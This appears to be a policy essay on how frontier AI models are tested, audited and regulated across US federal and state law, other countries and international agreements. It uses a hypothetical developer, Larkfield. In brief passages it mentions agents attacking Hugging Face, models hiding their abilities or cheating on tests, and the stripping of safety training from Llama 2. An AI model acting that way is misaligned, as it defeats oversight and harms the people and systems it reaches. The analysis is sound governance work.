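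The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The order relies on existing budgets. Storing sensitive details of several companies' models on federal systems could attract hackers. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so Larkfield couldn't use it to sue if officials leaked its secrets.

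On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to release it. In October Conner wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which needs access to American models to test them.

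Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models specifically to pass it. But the government could publish who decides, by what date, and how a company can appeal, all without revealing any of the tasks.

### Why critics call the system de facto licensing

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order expressly says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument more fully, based on events in the five weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called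 "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just watched officials shut down a rival's products. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the criticism isn't simply partisan.

Two companies' experience in one summer shows how unpredictable the consequences of a bad finding are, though it is thin evidence of a settled system. Larkfield might hear nothing, get a polite request to delay, or lose its product overnight. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning, "under criteria the public has never seen".

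Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart. But Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that the president may need power to restrict models temporarily. The proposed limits on that power include public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

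### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious civilian body to run federal tests, but under the executive order the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing The Information, reported plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run CAISSI.

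On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. According to the story, critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

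CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in.

Someone accountable to voters should decide whether to block a model, so reporting to the White House isn't wrong in itself. But CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports. If a political adviser softened its testers' finding that Larkfield's filter had failed, nobody outside the government would know. US road safety officials publish the results of their crash tests. CAISSI could similarly publish a summary of each test, without the details that would help an attacker.

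### Auditors that the company hires

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

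The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

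*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord sets no date for companies to finish their audits and no penalties for missing a deadline. Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards it will use, which the company being audited will write.

Suppose Larkfield signs the accord and pays an auditor $2 million a year. The auditor gets past the filter in an afternoon and says so in a written report to a board committee. The committee can order a repair, or it can decide that the problem is tolerable and hire a more lenient auditor next year. None of the accord's four steps would reveal the committee's choice to the public. The report might still help, because directors who ignored a written warning would find it hard to defend that decision in court after an accident.

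### What happens when the client pays

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both fees in a dispute over the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to independent directors and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

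Clients still pay their financial auditors, and the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks riskier audits to review, so the typical audit is probably better. But accountants have detailed standards and long experience, and AI auditors have little of either.

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from an experiment on factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did.

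For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much of the result was due to the central fund alone. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model hides its abilities. Even so, an arrangement almost identical to the accord's did badly when the researchers tested it against an alternative.

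### Certified private bodies in California

California's SB 813 lets the state certify auditors as independent verification organisations. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Applicants must show that they have enough technical experts and explain which tests and methods they would use. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and the criteria, but Newsom has told it to publish the criteria by May 2027.

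*SB 813*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. A certified body can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the body depends on the company for its operations or management. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing bodies for failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Each certified body must report annually on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

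A fixed fee doesn't remove the fear of losing the client. Suppose a certified body makes $500,000 a year in profit from Larkfield and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the body an expected

0.5 × 5 × $500,000 = $1.25 million.

If the agency assigned the auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years, Larkfield couldn't punish the auditor for a bad report during that time.

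The bigger limitation is that SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a certified body. It also doesn't give those bodies a right to see a model or require anyone to act on what they find. A company might volunteer for an audit because a court can consider it when someone sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to set minimum standards and stricter ones for the best systems. The final law is a much weaker check on developers, but it could supply vetted auditors for other laws. Illinois will need some when its yearly audits begin in 2028.

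### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a much more ambitious role for private bodies. *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023) argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A government would instead set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate at which safeguards fail, and license private regulators that could show they had a way to achieve them. Every covered company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the targets, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed.

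This would speed up revision, because a private regulator could replace an outdated test in weeks without waiting for a legislature. SB 813 includes the certified private bodies, but they would not be regulators, because the bill omits the government's target and the duty to hire such a body.

One objection is that private regulators would compete on leniency. Larkfield wants a certificate, and the easiest way for a regulator to please it is to ask for less. There is good evidence that this happens. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York, where private garages do the testing. Garages that faced more local competition passed more cars, and customers tended to leave garages that had failed their cars.

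Bond ratings followed a similar pattern. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's in the 1970s. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds while it charged the companies that issued them and Standard & Poor's charged investors. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

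Hadfield and Clark expect government oversight to prevent this, since a lenient regulator would miss its targets and lose its licence. That works if the government can measure the outcome. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so the government would have to measure something more frequent. Suppose the target is that filters miss at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and a private regulator certifies that Larkfield's filter meets it. Officials send 5,000 test requests of their own, and 25 get through when they expected at most about five. They then have strong grounds to question the certificate and to check the regulator's other clients.

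A regulatory market could reduce the number of public experts a country needs, but the government would still need testers good enough to catch a private regulator's mistakes. An agency in CAISSI's condition would struggle to supervise such a market.

### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would place evaluators inside frontier AI companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors. The bill, also called the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 with stronger enforcement. It also has sections on emergency shutdowns and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Mowshowitz reports that the bill comes from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author, and has the formal backing of the state's attorney general. The legislature hasn't yet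 debated it.

An evaluator who works inside the company can see things that an annual audit misses. Someone whose only job was to read test records might have noticed OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in July, although there were 70,000 messages to read. An embedded evaluator could also watch a model during training and internal use, and ask the engineers what worried them.

Checkers who work closely with a company find it harder to stay independent. In an extreme case from aviation, Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's designs on behalf of the FAA. They know the aircraft far better than most officials, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes found a 2016 company survey in which 39% of these employees reported possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does this work and prohibited managers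 from interfering with it.

Nuclear power offers a better model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every US power plant and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. AI evaluators could rotate among companies every year or two. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would also use government employees. Anthropic could redact METR's report on its research, but companies should be able to redact only genuine secrets from a regulator's findings.

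The table compares the arrangements that already exist.

| | Federal testers | Auditor under the accord | Certified body under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to 30 days with a covered model, if the developer agrees | Whatever the company allows | Whatever the company allows |
| Expertise | Strong on hacking and secret intelligence, but CAISSI is small and has lost staff | Depends on the firm, with no official minimum | The state checks it before certification |
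| Who pays | Taxpayers | The company | Usually the company, whatever the result |
| Who can dismiss them | The administration | The company | The company can end the contract, and the state can withdraw certification |
| What follows a bad finding | Anything from silence to a shutdown, under unpublished criteria | A report to the board | Nothing automatic |

None of these checkers is independent of both the company and the politicians in office. A state could make evaluators much more independent by certifying them, paying them from a levy on developers, and assigning them to companies for fixed terms. The state would also have to set out in law what happens after a serious finding. For example, the finding could go to the regulator and the company's board on the same day, and the company could have 30 days to fix the fault or show that the evaluator was wrong.

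### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

There are few companies to check, so the country wouldn't need many evaluators. A team of eight for each of the five or so leading laboratories would total about 40 people. At $500,000 each for pay and support, they would cost about $20 million a year, which is twice CAISI's budget, but the companies could easily afford it.

Checking one model for all four dangers in the EU's Code would take 16 person-months at the pace of the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. A team of eight could therefore check six models a year if they took no leave and did not investigate incidents.

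Few people can design new tests and notice when a model is cheating on them. Many of them work for the companies that need checking, which can offer shares worth far more than a public salary. The six signatories of the accord, the EU's independent testing and the Illinois audits will all draw on this same small group. More money for computers wouldn't solve the shortage. The AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, for example, cost little to run but took a long time to build.

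Strict rules on conflicts of interest would further shrink the group of qualified evaluators. Suppose 200 people worldwide are qualified to lead an evaluation and 120 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past two years. Banning all 120 would leave 80. A narrower rule could stop evaluators from assessing a former employer or its close partners, make them sell any shares in AI developers, and bar them from joining a company for a year after assessing it. Someone who recently left one developer could then test its rivals' models. They might be biased towards finding fault, but this is less dangerous than the bias of an evaluator who wants a job at the company.

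## How do state, national and international rules fit together?

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could one day have evaluators from California and the Commerce Department judging the same model by different standards. Congress could prevent this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, or it could set a national minimum and let states go further. Nobody has similar authority over national governments, so countries' rules fit together only as far as governments and companies choose.

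### Three years without state rules

The discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

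According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft bill would have "federalized" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by applying similar duties nationwide and letting state attorneys general help enforce them. It would have preempted California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of the state's watermarking law. States would have kept their laws on how companies deploy AI and their general laws on matters such as privacy and product liability. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

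The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss self-harm with children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat this apparent deployment rule as a development rule. Bullock expects courts to consider what a law does as well as how it is worded. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of Texas and Colorado law too.

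For Larkfield, the draft would have loosened some duties and tightened others. The company would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, instead of New York's 72 hours. But the draft didn't require an incident to have caused harm, so Larkfield might have had more incidents to report.

The draft would have had a bigger effect on laws that states hadn't yet written. If it had become law on 1 March 2027, no state could have enforced new rules on model development until 1 March 2030. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so California could probably have enforced SB 53 again on that date, but the text would have been nearly four and a half years old. Trahan's office argued that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged, but Congress could also have extended the ban.

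The sponsors narrowed the ban after these criticisms. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, limited preemption to the catastrophic risks the federal rules would cover, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that federal law would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Stan reported that the draft senators were negotiating in September would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills (Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI) would preempt stronger state laws, a reversal that Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

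### The case for one rule and the case for a floor

Companies that want a single national rule usually cite the cost of complying with many state laws. To use invented numbers, if each state's law cost Larkfield $400,000 a year and 20 states had one, the total would be $8 million a year, or 0.4% of its revenue. The total would be lower if states kept copying one another, as New York and Illinois largely copied California.

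Conflicting duties are a better argument, but most of the differences so far aren't conflicts. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Two state laws would conflict if, for example, one made Larkfield keep records of suspicious requests for a year and the other made it delete them after 30 days. Congress could settle such conflicts individually, without overriding a whole area of state law.

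A stronger reason for national rules is that the federal government can do things states can't. Bullock argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex audit scheme for out-of-state technology companies, and that its law doesn't expressly let any agency write detailed rules for auditors. California can't make xAI improve its safety framework, which Bullock calls "barebones", as long as the framework covers the required subjects. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, many times its current budget.

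Leaving the matter to California also raises a democratic objection. SB 27 would slow research whose benefits and dangers affect people in every state, but only Californians elect the legislature that will vote on it.

Supporters of a federal floor answer that states act sooner. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That same month, California enacted its certification scheme for auditors, and Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling".

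However, states aren't always quicker to revise their existing rules. The June draft would have let the Commerce Secretary update key definitions by regulation, whereas California's definitions change only when the legislature votes. The federal rule could have been easier to update, but only if the Secretary wanted to update it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If federal rules set only a minimum, states can still act when federal officials won't.

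Congress could compromise between a single national standard and separate state rules by letting one or two states go further on AI, as US law does for car emissions. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for a waiver, and other states can then copy its rules. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards instead of fifty. But the federal government can withdraw its permission, as it did in June 2025, when President Trump signed resolutions cancelling California's waivers for its electric vehicle rules.

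A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, seems the better choice while the federal requirements are untested. If Congress set strong standards and an agency showed that it could enforce them, preempting state laws on exactly the same subjects would do little harm. Even then, the state laws should stay in force until the federal ones apply. Because SAFE AI has an 18-month wait, preempting state laws as soon as it is signed could leave developers with almost no binding safety rules during that time.

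### The challenge based on interstate commerce

Opponents of state laws can also go to court. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and interstate commerce is one of the grounds listed in the order.

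Two cases about Californian pork show how such a challenge might go. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere, but it applied equally to Californian farmers. But in 2012, the court unanimously struck down California's rules on slaughtering pigs that couldn't walk. Congress had already passed a law preventing states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses, and California couldn't avoid that law by banning the sale of the meat.

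AI companies have more to gain from a preemption clause than from a constitutional challenge. SB 53 seems relatively safe from such a challenge because it applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and publishing a safety framework is a fairly light burden. New York's RAISE Act may be safer, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 has no such limit. Both laws also have severability clauses, so if a court struck down one provision, the rest could survive.

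SB 27 would be easier to challenge in court. If Larkfield's chips were in Texas, California's cap would restrict research in Texas. The cap could cost billions of dollars, and a judge might have to weigh that cost against a reduction in risk that nobody can measure well. In the 2023 case, the justices disagreed about whether judges should even try to weigh such different things. California could strengthen its position by showing that the danger to its own residents is the same wherever a company does the research.

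### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates chatbots before launch, but its binding rules mainly concern the content of their answers. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. China's cybersecurity standards committee added pass marks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. A company asks its model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

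The EU and US state laws lack numbers like these. But the standard's 31 risks include political subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, and a model could pass while being very good at designing a virus. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they don't cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

China relies on guidance for frontier risks. The same committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version has more detail on loss of control and on AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it carries no penalties of its own. Officials can revise such guidance quickly. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees registration, could also turn parts of it into conditions for approving a service.

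South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, along with other conditions, so the government can change the threshold without a vote in parliament. Enforcement is weak because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000, or what Larkfield earns in five minutes) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

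The United Kingdom has gone furthest in testing models without placing legal duties on developers. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute gets access to models by agreement with their developers. It can replace a test as soon as it has built a better one, which is faster than any legislature can change a law, but a bad result doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

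| | What it requires | How it changes | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration and content tests for public services, with guidance on frontier risks | New standards and official guidance | Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea | Risk management and incident monitoring for the largest models | Presidential decree for the threshold, parliament for the duties | Science ministry |
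| United Kingdom | Voluntary access for government testers | The institute changes its own tests | AI Security Institute |

A country could usefully combine testers like Britain's with a threshold that ministers can adjust, as in South Korea, and apply pass marks like China's to dangerous abilities. So far, each country has only part of that system.

### International promises

The most specific international promises come from companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, they agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

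Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy, and nobody could penalise a company for falling short. METR's 2025 comparison covered policies from only 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. The Midas Project graded companies on how well they had kept the commitments. According to CSIS, it gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall short, which was close to the central promise made in Seoul.

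On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports. The United States and China didn't sign, though both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks, in 2023. Google and Meta didn't sign either.

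Shared alerts could still be valuable, because a company that discovered a jailbreak could warn its rivals before criminals found it. But without Google and Meta, the alert system would lack two of the largest developers.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. A year is probably enough to agree on a statement of principles, but a binding treaty with inspections would take much longer and would have little effect on frontier AI unless the United States and China joined. A more realistic aim for the first year would be a common definition of a serious incident and a list of officials to call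 when one happens.

### Do strict rules spread, or do releases move elsewhere?

A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training or testing in one large market can affect users everywhere. OpenAI, for example, uses one document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. But CSIS doubts that the similarity between American and European rules comes from a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide and other governments follow. President Biden's 2023 executive order came before the EU had settled its rules for these models, and many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU Code.

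Rules about what a company offers to customers spread less easily, because the company can block users in one place. In May 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. Ireland's privacy regulator objected to a planned launch in June, and Google released Bard in the EU in July with more privacy controls. In June 2024 Apple withheld its AI features from EU users because of competition law, and it released them there the following spring. Meta went further in its licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, which denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation.

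These cases show that companies delay or withhold products, but the disputes mostly concerned privacy or competition. They are weak evidence about frontier safety laws, whose main costs are testing and paperwork. Suppose Larkfield earns $300 million a year in Europe and would spend $20 million on European safety rules. It would lose $25 million in sales by staying out for a month, so it would probably comply. But a rule that cut its research worldwide by a third might lead it to leave a small market. Leaving California would be harder, since several of its main rivals and many of its customers are there.

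If a company withholds a dangerous model from a country with strict rules, people there may be no safer. Someone in another country could use the model to grow a virus that spreads across the border, or to attack a hospital's computers from abroad. To reduce catastrophic risk, a rule has to influence how a company builds and protects its model, wherever that happens. A national ban on sales can't do that unless the market is too valuable for the company to lose.

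A developer's home government has much more power over the developer's models than other governments do. When US export controls aimed at foreign users took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, other countries' governments had no part in the decision, even if their hospitals or software companies relied on the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company in Seoul or Paris running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, couldn't have lost access in this way. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model closely and small companies adapt it cheaply. But because users don't depend on the developer for access, these models are very hard to regulate once they are released.

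Suppose Larkfield publishes a model's weights on 1 September 2027, and on 1 January 2028 a new law requires a filter that blocks a newly discovered kind of biological misuse. Larkfield can add the filter to the version on its own computers within days. Regulators can order websites to remove the file and make companies that offer the model as a service add the filter. They can't remove or change a copy already on someone's laptop, and the owner can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts.

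Safeguards inside the model may not last either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for small models with material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities, and they resisted later attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might be able to look up what was filtered out.

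Requirements for open-weight models therefore have to apply mostly before release. Testers should remove the safeguards, retrain the model as an attacker would and give it good tools. They should also leave a wider safety margin than for a model the developer can withdraw, because those tools will improve for years. A regulator could require the developer to offer the model only on its own servers for, say, six months before publishing the weights. Users would find some of the unexpected dangers while the developer could still act on them. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, so it should apply only to models near a capability threshold.

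No single country can make a rule delaying open-weight releases work everywhere. If the United States delayed them and China didn't, developers and criminals in either country could download the Chinese model the same day. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so American limits on closed models can provide about that much time to fix software flaws or prepare other defences. Getting more time would require an agreement with China on which weights nobody should publish. The Paris Call can't help with this because China didn't sign it.
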